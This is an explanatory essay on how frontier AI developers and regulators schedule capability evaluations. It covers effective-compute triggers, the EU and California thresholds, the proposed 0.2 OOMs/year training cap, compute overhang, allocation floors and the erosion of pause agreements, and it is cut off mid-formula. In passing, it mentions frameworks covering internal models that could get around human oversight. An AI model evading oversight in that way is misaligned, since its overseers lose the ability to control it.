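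In the comprehensive assessment, evaluators had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any "Capability Threshold", a preset level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Evaluators mapped out how a model could cause harm and tested it for the necessary skills. They used versions without safety training and tried to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could. They also informally forecast how much the results would improve before the next round. Anthropic wanted the tests and the decision finished within about a month of the trigger.

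If evaluators could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. The company would then strengthen its safeguards and check that the model was not also close to the next threshold. Until the stronger security was in place, it would pause the training of any new model that became as capable as this one.

### Why evaluators leave a margin

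A company relies on a safety test's result until the next test, but the result only applies to the model as it was on the day of testing. If a model passes just below a dangerous level of ability, a little more training could push it past that level months before anyone tests it again. Evaluators therefore need to warn the company while the model is still below that level.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set this margin at a factor of six in effective compute. Its tests were supposed to establish that a model was at least that far from the next danger level. With tests at every fourfold rise, a model that had just passed could grow fourfold and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level when the next round began. That remainder has to cover growth during the tests themselves. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises by a quarter during a month of testing, making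 the total increase about fivefold, which is within the margin. If testing took 11 weeks, as long as METR's investigation at Anthropic, the total increase would be about sevenfold, which exceeds it.

The factor of six was hard to establish. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that factor, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The company dropped the factor in October 2024.

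Version 2.2 kept a safety margin but did not quantify it. Evaluators had to allow for the possibility that, in the months after testing, customers would fine-tune a model or someone would steal and improve it. If a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next step in compute to less than fourfold. Because such future effects are very difficult to estimate, as Anthropic acknowledged, a company can follow a testing interval exactly without knowing whether it is short enough.

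### How long each interval lasts

The time a trigger allows between tests depends on the size of the step, k, and the yearly growth factor, g:

months between tests = 12 × log(k) / log(g)

The table uses the current fivefold yearly growth in training compute and adds different rates of algorithmic progress, for which estimates vary widely.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in the quantity counted | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
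|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 5× | 5 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 3× | 15× | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 10× | 50× | 2 months | 4 months | 5–6 months |

With a trigger based on effective compute, evaluations come sooner when algorithms improve faster, without anyone rewriting the rule. With a trigger based on raw training compute, evaluators would still wait ten months, and at the tenfold rate effective compute would have grown about 29-fold by then.

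Anthropic's two conditions are met at the same time when effective compute grows 16-fold a year. If growth is slower, the six-month limit comes first and the compute trigger has no effect. At current hardware growth, the compute trigger matters only if algorithms become at least 3.2 times as efficient each year. That rate is close to the usual historical estimate of threefold and well below several newer estimates.

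These intervals are averages, but training compute rises in large steps from one model to the next. If a 90-day training run uses ten times as much compute as the last tested model, with unchanged methods, it reaches four times that model's compute on day 36. If training continues during a month of tests, the new model will have used more than seven times its predecessor's compute when the results come in. A twofold trigger would require tests on days 18, 36 and 72, followed perhaps by a long gap until the next run. Evaluators working to a compute trigger should expect bursts of work with little to do in between.

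### The twofold and sixfold steps at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a smaller step. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2023 promise to evaluate all its frontier models, including at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) combined testing with forecasts of future risks, meant to give the company lead time for safety and security measures. The tests covered models fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to show OpenAI the worst case it knew of. Repeating all of this every two to three months, as the table implies, would have been a heavy burden.

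Google DeepMind chose a larger step. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. This sixfold step between tests is easily confused with Anthropic's factor of six, which was the margin below a danger level. At any growth rate in the table, DeepMind's three-month limit would have come before its sixfold step. The framework's 2025 versions kept early-warning tests but no longer gave a fixed compute step.

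OpenAI now organizes much of its testing around releases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, provides for a set of evaluations before a model is deployed. OpenAI may also assess models during development and after release. It treats a single round of test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI has sometimes acted as though a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

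METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found provisions on the frequency of testing in nine of them. The exceptions were Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI. Tests typically take place before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Release is a convenient time to test models, but companies also use models they have not released. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that get around human oversight. One of the main advantages of a compute trigger over a rule tied to release is that it applies to every model, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

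### Anthropic's change to Risk Reports

Anthropic relaxed its schedule in two steps. Its first policy allowed at most three months between evaluations, and the company exceeded that limit by three days in 2024. It said its teams had used the extra time to get better results out of the model. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company concluded that the limit had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024, it extended the limit to six months and kept the fourfold trigger.

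The second step was a complete rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February and has no compute trigger. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. Each report describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic has to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

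Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps this schedule. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

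Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than the company expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and a company might find it impossible to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. Anthropic also feared that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

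The same ambiguity affected the threshold for automating research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

These are reasons for restructuring the policy as a whole. Anthropic did not say why it dropped the fourfold trigger in particular. The slowness of studies is relevant to the trigger, though, because even evaluations that start on time may not finish before the next model arrives.

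Anthropic's schedule now sets when it publishes rather than when it tests. The company still issues a system card, a document with test results, when it releases a model, so it may be testing as often as before. Outsiders also learn more under the new system. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, were critical at first but became more positive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they welcome the coverage of internal models and the explanations of why the company decided to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic still judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and must bring in outside reviewers only under narrow conditions.

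Tests scheduled by the calendar do not become more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises about fourfold in six months, the same increase that triggered tests under the old rule. Anthropic gives an example of much faster growth in its definition of automated research. It treats a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as normal, with threefold growth in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. Twice that pace would be 81-fold a year. Effective compute would then rise ninefold in six months, and the old rule would have required tests in less than four months.

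The separate analyses between reports could fill this gap, but they depend on Anthropic's own view of what counts as "significantly more capable", which the policy doesn't define numerically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the periodic reports among the most important commitments, but thinks the policy as a whole rests on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time.

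### Fixed thresholds in law

Legislators have used compute to decide which AI models their rules cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold as technology improves.

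California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they determine whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

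Ten thousand H100s could reach the European training compute threshold in about a month and the Californian one in about ten months. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

One practical advantage of a fixed compute threshold over a capability test is that a developer can calculate the compute of a planned training run before it begins, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. Regulators therefore learn early which companies to watch. But the threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve, and it doesn't indicate when to test again, since a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with a hundred times as much are both above the European threshold.

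The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, adds a schedule for evaluations. Companies that sign it carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the European market. Afterwards, for as long as the model is in use, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. They can define these by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the compute used to answer queries, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools. For example, a trigger point could be a fourfold rise in effective compute or a set date. For their most capable models, companies generally also update their report to the Commission at least every six months.

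California also schedules reports by the calendar once a developer passes the threshold. Large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Williams and Freund find Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent in content with the reports expected in California and under the European Code. Companies and regulators use similar intervals of three to six months, and compute mainly determines who has to report.

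### Measurement and discretion

The developer measures its own effective compute, and small choices in how it does so can determine whether it has to run a comprehensive assessment. Suppose older models gained 5 points on a set of benchmarks with each doubling of compute, and a new model scores 10 points above the last one assessed. This equals two doublings, or exactly the fourfold increase that triggers an assessment. If the true gain was 6 points per doubling, the increase is only 3.2-fold and no assessment is required. If it was 4 points, the increase is 5.7-fold and the assessment is overdue.

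The choice of tasks matters just as much. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. If a model's improvement is equivalent to eight times the compute in coding but twice the compute in science, weighting the two equally on a logarithmic scale gives a fourfold increase. Raising the weight of science to 60% lowers the figure to 3.5. Neither choice would be dishonest, but a company in a hurry to release a model would have a reason to prefer the lower figure. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and reserved the right to replace the metric.

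The wording also left room for judgment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether a model needed full testing, and the tests should "ideally" end within about a month. These words make it hard for outsiders to show that the company has broken its promise. Discretion can also improve safety, since the Responsible Scaling Officer could order tests that the numerical thresholds did not require. It would be safer to let officials add tests but not skip them.

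### Sudden gains and slow tests

Even an accurate figure for effective compute is an average over many tasks. A model could improve fourfold by this measure and gain little ability to carry out cyberattacks, or improve twofold and learn the one step in an attack that earlier models always failed. In 2024, Anthropic judged that improvements were still smooth enough for rough forecasts to be acceptable, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

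Sudden gains can also come from outside pretraining. A trigger based only on the pretrained model would miss improvements in post-training, such as those that put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5. New tools can also change a model's capabilities without any training. Anthropic's six-month rule was a backstop for both, but six months is a long time when developers complete a new model every month or two.

The problem of slow tests is harder to fix. At tenfold algorithmic progress, a fourfold trigger leaves about four months between rounds, and a month of testing takes up a quarter of that. A laboratory study with human volunteers, or a set of tasks that each take a person several weeks, may not fit. Evaluators who shorten such studies to meet the deadline repeat the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its three-month limit. If the studies run past the deadline instead, the results apply to a model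 that the company has already replaced.

Companies can reduce this conflict by separating quick tests from slow ones. Automated tests are quick enough to run each time compute doubles, which is roughly how Anthropic's preliminary assessments worked. Long studies can run continuously on the best model available, with a larger margin to allow for AI progress before they finish, though companies would still have to guess how large that margin should be.

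### The case for a rough trigger

Supporters of a compute trigger can concede most of this. At worst, a false alarm makes evaluators do a round of unnecessary work, while a missed capability could let a company use or sell a dangerous model for months without the right safeguards. Because the second error is so much worse, it makes sense to accept a trigger that often goes off too early. Adding a time limit also caps the harm from bad measurements, because a company that underestimates its effective compute still has to test within six months.

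A numerical trigger also makes it clear when a company has failed to follow it. Anthropic could report that it was three days late only because its policy contained a deadline. A rule that requires testing once a model has become "significantly more capable" sets no clear date by which the test is due. Companies also have less reason to avoid a trigger that immediately requires only a test than a threshold that could halt development. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's argument that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level, because costly safeguards or a pause would follow.

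The strongest evidence against scheduling evaluations by compute growth is Anthropic's own experience, in which a tight schedule produced worse tests. However, the three-month calendar limit caused the trouble, and Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger when it relaxed that limit. Its experience therefore supports longer intervals and less demanding first-stage tests, but is only weak evidence against counting compute. A company that already reports every six months could restore the fourfold trigger as an additional condition with little extra work. The trigger would hardly ever require an extra round of tests in a year of ordinary progress, but it would require one about every four months if AI systems sped up research enough to double the pace of progress.

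## Compute growth as a speed limit, and the problem of unused hardware

A speed limit restricts how much compute a developer may use, whereas an evaluation trigger allows any amount as long as the developer's models keep passing their tests. Some proposals cap the size of training runs, and others cap the share of a company's chips that it may use to develop better models.

### The 0.2 OOMs a year target

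In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposed that humanity keep the growth of machine learning training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year from 2020 until 2050. The figure came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI.

The AI proposal was modeled on the Paris climate agreement, in which governments committed to keeping global warming well below 2°C. Countries with very different energy policies could accept that number and share an idea of success. The AI proposal leaves open both how to reach its target and why, so that people with different policies and worries can support it.

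It also leaves the exact measure open but suggests the "effective training footprint", which starts as the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model from scratch. A model built on an earlier one inherits the earlier model's footprint, and if a developer joins several models into one system, their footprints add up. Without these rules, a developer could evade the limit by splitting one large run into ten smaller ones. If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a given test score by a factor of r, the footprint of every model that uses the innovation rises by the same factor.

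The cap for any year Y follows from one formula:

log₁₀(cap in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs at the start of 2022. The cap rises by 58% a year from there, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2027, 10²⁶ in 2032 and about 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050. Training runs were growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year in 2023, so ten years of growth at that rate would have taken 25 years under the cap.

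Individual chips in leading clusters also get faster by about 0.2 OOMs a year. A developer that replaced its chips every year with the same number of new ones, and trained for the same length of time, would therefore stay almost exactly at the limit.

### Where real models would fall

Solving the formula for Y gives the date on which a model of a given size becomes permissible:

Y = 2022 + (log₁₀(footprint) − 24) / 0.2

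In 2023 the best estimate of GPT-4's training compute was 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its logarithm is 25.45, which gives Y = 2029.24, or 29 March 2029, six years after the actual release. Epoch AI has since put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which moves the date to August 2028.

The table applies the formula to some later models, counting only raw FLOP. The figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a guess from an online discussion, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, and Epoch AI calls its own figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

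| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Permitted from | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | August 2028 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | November 2029 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | November 2032 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | June 2035 | Epoch AI |
| Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | July 2037 | *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* |

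Grok 4 was about a hundred times over the limit when xAI released it. The delays also get longer, because the frontier grows much faster than the limit. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the target doesn't permit until 2027. It projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, five years before the target would permit any.

The clause on algorithms would make the limit far stricter. Suppose methods have become three times as efficient each year since 2022 and all of that gain counts toward the footprint. The footprint of a model from mid-2025 is then about 47 times its raw FLOP, and Grok 4 would not be permitted until late 2043. The permitted footprint rises by 0.2 OOMs a year while efficiency rises by 0.48, so the raw compute allowed falls by almost half every year. At the start of 2026 the largest permitted run would have used about 8 ×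 10²² FLOP, a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

Supporters of 58% annual growth probably did not have this in mind. The clause applies only to "major" innovations, which gives regulators some discretion, but they would still have to choose a value for r. Even one innovation may not have a fixed r, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale.

### Objections and the basket of benchmarks

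One objection in the comments on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* was that the starting date put GPT-4 over the limit before anyone had agreed to it, so every company without a comparable model would have to accept second-class status until 2029. The author replied that if the cap started on the day of the negotiations, anyone who wanted a looser cap would gain by stalling. That incentive would be strong now, because frontier training compute grows 0.5 OOMs a year faster than the cap, and each year of delay would raise every later limit about threefold.

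The author also pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation regime let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The critic answered that those powers could threaten anyone who broke the rules, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The starting date is even harder to defend now, because governments that adopted the formula today would have to withdraw every leading model or exempt them all.

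Another reader doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on decentralized training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites. The author replied that the proposal is a target, not a policy, which leaves the enforcement problem to whoever writes the policy. A low cap makes that problem harder. The largest run permitted at the start of 2026, 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, takes 10,000 H100s only 18 days, so many companies could exceed it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) notes that regulators can monitor runs above 10²⁶ FLOP much more easily than runs above 10²⁰.

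The most basic objection was that a fixed growth rate has nothing to do with safety. One reader preferred a moratorium until people understood AI better by some measure, and remarked that climate agreements don't allow a fixed rise in temperature every decade. The author replied that the target amounts to a moratorium until 2029. That doesn't explain why the cap should then rise by 58% a year regardless of what researchers have learned. The proposal's best reason for going slowly is economic: society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth brings little extra benefit.

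One commenter suggested limiting results instead of compute. Developers could raise the average score on a basket of benchmarks by only a set percentage each year, so the limit would cover gains from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as hardware. The author liked the idea, compared it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, and proposed that regulators still cap training compute but use the basket to adjust the cap. For example, if new methods reached last year's scores with a third of the compute, regulators could cut the cap to a third of its previous level.

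The commenter later noticed that developers could move into fields the basket didn't cover. To address this, regulators could add each new field with a low starting limit, set at what existing general models could already do there.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar division of labor. It would keep compute as the main threshold, because tests of dangerous capabilities can't reveal risks nobody has thought of. Broad capability tests would show when a model had matched the previous best with less compute, and regulators would then lower the threshold. This is better than guessing r, but the cap on raw compute would still have to keep falling.

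### What compute overhang means

The longest-standing objection concerns compute overhang, which is existing hardware that developers do not yet use for their largest permitted or actual training run. AI Impacts measures it by how much leading developers could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. If the 0.2 OOMs target had been in force at the start of 2026, the cap would have been 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 80 times that much compute in 2025, so the overhang would have been at least 1.9 OOMs.

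The term "hardware overhang" has an older meaning that causes confusion. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it to describe a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone first develops the software. Once one such system exists, many copies can run right away. A cap on training runs doesn't prevent this, because companies can keep buying chips to serve their customers.

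The overhang argument is that it might be safer to let developers use new compute as it arrives than to cap it. Chipmakers keep improving and selling chips while a cap is in force. When the cap ends, or a developer finds a way around it, a developer can put the accumulated hardware into one training run, and capabilities jump. Safety researchers then have little time to study the intermediate models, which they could have studied for years if growth had been steady.

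Commenters on the 0.2 OOMs target suggested avoiding this by letting the cap rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. A cap that doubles every 18 months would do that, and would also rise a little faster than chip performance per dollar. But the world's stock of AI chips grows faster still, at 2.6-fold a year, because buyers also spend more. Over three years the stock would grow about 18-fold and the cap fourfold. If one developer's chips grew in line with the world's, its overhang would increase by a factor of 4.4, compared with 18 under a fixed cap.

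### How large the jump would be

According to AI Impacts, overhang leads to a sudden jump only if the restriction ends abruptly or fails, and developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. If they resume at their old pace, a two-year pause delays them by two years and there is no jump. Developers would probably catch up only partly. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before, and developers would also have missed the revenue, staff and research tools that better models bring. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually, or continuing safety audits after the ceiling is removed.

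*Against argument from overhang risk* (2023) prompted a much-discussed estimate from a reader. The reader calculated that after a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, algorithms would be 64 times better, and developers would spend eight times as much, for a combined increase of about 32,000-fold. The hardware factor of 64 assumes that compute per dollar quadruples every year. At the 1.49-fold annual rate that Epoch AI measures, that factor is only 3.3. Combining this slower rate with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms reduces the total to about 700-fold.

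That would still be a frightening jump, but at current rates, three years without a pause would multiply effective compute by nearly 3,400. In this example, the pause leaves developers behind the old trend even after the jump, and the harm comes from how suddenly compute increases.

*Against argument from overhang risk* replies that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI development needs, so investors would put less money into new chips and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. It also argues that an overhang does harm only if developers use it up faster than they would otherwise have passed through the dangerous stage. If that stage would have lasted two years, and exploiting the spare hardware also takes two years of experiments and construction, the overhang does not shorten it.

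Commenters objected that most demand for AI chips would survive a cap on the largest training runs, since companies would still want to run existing models. Later evidence supports them. OpenAI uses most of its compute to serve users and run experiments, and such a cap might not restrict either. The cap probably wouldn't depress the chip market, at least while the permitted models earned money, though a ban on all AI development might well do so.

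### Gloor's distinction between two phases of spending

Gloor (2023) argues in *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* that the effect of a cap depends on how much more developers are willing to spend. During a "ramp-up" phase, training runs grow because developers spend more on them and chips get cheaper. Once spending is "ramped up", the largest runs cost as much as the leading developer will pay. They then grow only as chips get cheaper and, more slowly, as the economy grows.

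The overhang argument works if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, takes too much compute for anyone to build during the ramp-up. Without a cap, developers would reach their spending limit first and then approach the dangerous level slowly. A cap would leave them with unspent money, which they could use to reach that level in one jump.

If transformative AI arrives during the ramp-up, developers will have money in reserve with or without a cap, and faster progress now mainly brings the danger forward. Opponents of a cap must therefore either be confident that transformative AI is far off or accept a worse outcome if it comes soon in exchange for a better one if it comes late. Gloor rejects both positions, arguing that slowing down too early may do little harm, while slowing down too late can't be undone.

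Developers are still ramping up compute in 2026, and forecasters expect a slowdown between 2028 and 2030. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives its team's median dates for the Automated Coder as 2027 to 2030, nearly the same period. People who expect the Automated Coder in 2027 have little reason to worry about overhang from a cap, but there is more reason to worry if it arrives well into the 2030s.

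### Evidence from other technologies

If overhang were common, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 performance curves and an earlier set of 21 case studies. The researcher looked for technologies that progressed steadily, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because an important input had kept improving.

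The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it never quite returned to the prewar trend, and another pause followed.

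Other candidates fit less well. Optical cables stalled and then caught up completely, but the delay was technical, because the next generation needed three changes at once. When the United States ended its prohibition of alcohol in 1933, consumption was lower than before the ban, though no good price data exist. Supporters of nuclear power hope lighter regulation would make reactors ten times cheaper, but they don't expect the millionfold drop that the price trend of the 1960s would imply by now.

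AI Impacts suggests several explanations. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or give way to other rules. American scientists suspended all recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the suspension a year later. Investors and students may also lose interest in a technology that governments ban, and an input may improve more slowly once its main customer stops buying.

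A reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* proposed the Washington naval treaty as another example. The treaty limited warship building between the world wars, and the US Navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. The researcher looked into it and found that the data were unreliable, with some figures off by a factor of ten. Among the other great powers, at most Italy showed a similar pattern. The United States was also at war and would have built many ships anyway.

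The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest. Most of those technologies never had a pause imposed from outside, so they could not have shown an overhang. Only a few tests remain, and one of them, the land speed record, partly showed an overhang. Record-breaking cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving while the record stood still. A cap on the largest training runs is more like that case than like a ban on a whole industry. A commenter quoted by AI Impacts adds that many technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, whereas AI may depend on compute, which gets cheaper during a pause. Still, the history does show that people should not assume that a pause will normally end in a full return to trend.

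### Overhang when AI does the research

Unused hardware matters more once AI systems can do AI research, because spare chips can then run more AI systems doing research as well as larger training runs. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) applies this argument to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. In Plan A, governments hold back better algorithms from about 2030 while companies keep adding hardware. The stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

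The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as without the extra hardware, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

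Plan A tries to prevent this by having each side place its data centers where the other can destroy them in response to cheating. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, since it would lose its own data centers in return and might not stop its rival.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* leans toward the opposite policy, in which governments stop hardware growth and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that went badly, they could build more data centers, whereas destroying existing ones would be politically very hard. But capability gained from more hardware is probably safer. Companies can run large models that reason in readable text, while better software may produce models whose reasoning people can't follow. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

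*Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the plan, questions how much speed matters. What researchers know about controlling AI when the explosion begins may matter more, and an agreement gives them years to learn. Both arguments are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions. Which should carry more weight depends on how likely the agreement is to collapse, and nobody can estimate that well.

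Plan A includes a speed limit on hardware. Governments cap the production of chips and robots at fourfold growth a year and require permits. Sales of AI compute now grow 2.5-fold a year, so the limit would have no effect on chips today. It would start to matter once AI had accelerated manufacturing.

### Limiting the share of compute instead

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed another kind of limit for American companies. They could own as many chips as they liked but would have to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the group describes its proposals as tentative. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap while governments prepare something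 better.

The customer floor lets companies keep earning money while it takes chips away from research. At OpenAI, which divided its compute about evenly between customers and research and development in 2025, the compute available for improving models would fall roughly tenfold. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also yield some capability gains, equivalent to another 5% of compute, which makes the effective cut about fivefold. By the group's estimate of how much experiments matter, running fewer experiments would by itself cut research effort by about half. The company would also have smaller training runs and fewer AI researchers.

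The floors limit the share of its compute that a company can use for capabilities research, not its total compute, so companies can offset the cut by buying more chips. A company whose total compute grows fourfold a year makes up for a fivefold cut in about 14 months. By then it does as much capabilities research as it did before the floors, though still far less than it would have done without them.

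The floors also cause most of their delay while AI is still relatively weak, which the AI Futures Project counts as a serious drawback. The delay comes early because research speeds up as AI does more of it. Suppose four equal steps in capability would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months at full speed, and the floors make each step take three times as long. They add 24 months to the first step and only three to the last. More than half of the extra time comes before the second step begins. If the stock of chips grows in the meantime, the floors delay the later steps even less, because 5% of a larger stock supports more research.

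Extra time is worth more late in AI development, when systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research and for helping governments respond. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer a ceiling on each company's assessed risk, if competent assessors existed. Early delay also has some value while security is poor, because a company that trains weaker models has less for China or anyone else to steal and gains time to improve its defenses.

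Allocation floors also produce overhang. A company that broke the rules and moved all its chips to capabilities research would have 20 times as much compute for that research. This ratio stays the same however long the floors last, although the absolute amount of compute available for a breakout grows every year. Under the 0.2 OOMs target, the gap keeps widening as long as the stock of chips grows faster than the cap. The AI Futures Project worries about overhang mainly in international agreements, which could last for years or decades. It estimates that China would catch up with the United States within about a year if American companies stopped, so rules in one country couldn't last long enough to build up much spare hardware.

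### How regulators could check compliance

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the work into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare it to taxation. A tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold part of it from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. For compute, governments would set the limits first. They could then require licenses for chips, checks on who buys them, or hardware that blocks training beyond a set amount. Inspectors would examine records and supply chains to find violations, and governments would use the findings to revise the rules. Some of the hardware controls still need development.

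To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors need to find every large cluster and learn how long it was used on one model. They also need the model's history, because the compute used for any model it builds on counts toward its total. Allocation floors require less searching, since they apply to a few known companies, but inspectors have to know what the chips are being used for. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and record the work as customer use. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Auditors with the access of a senior employee would check the accounts. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be sufficient.

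The safety floor raises another problem, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and a regulator would struggle to tell which purpose a project serves. Requiring publication is meant to solve this, since a company that used its safety compute to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the results and most of the code. But too much openness could make the research less useful, since companies wouldn't test their most valuable methods if they had to reveal them. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety floor at 5%, low enough to do no harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the publication rules work.

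An agreement between countries would need stronger proof, because a government has more ways than a company to hide chips or tamper with equipment. Monitoring devices on the network connections inside data centers could help show whether chips were serving users or training a model. These devices can't find data centers that a country hasn't declared, so inspectors would also have to trace the chips.

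## How compute growth shortens the life of a pause

If two rival countries agree to stop making their AI systems more capable but chipmakers keep selling to both, the time either country would need to gain an advantage by cheating in secret gets shorter every month. Its rival would therefore have less time to notice and respond. The agreement could be safe in its first year and unsafe by its third, even if neither country had cheated.

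In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) models how compute growth shortens a three-year pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main example, both governments have good reason to keep the agreement only until month 18.9.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

In the model, compute doubles every six months. Capability, F, is 0 at the Automated Coder milestone and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at the rate

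dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5

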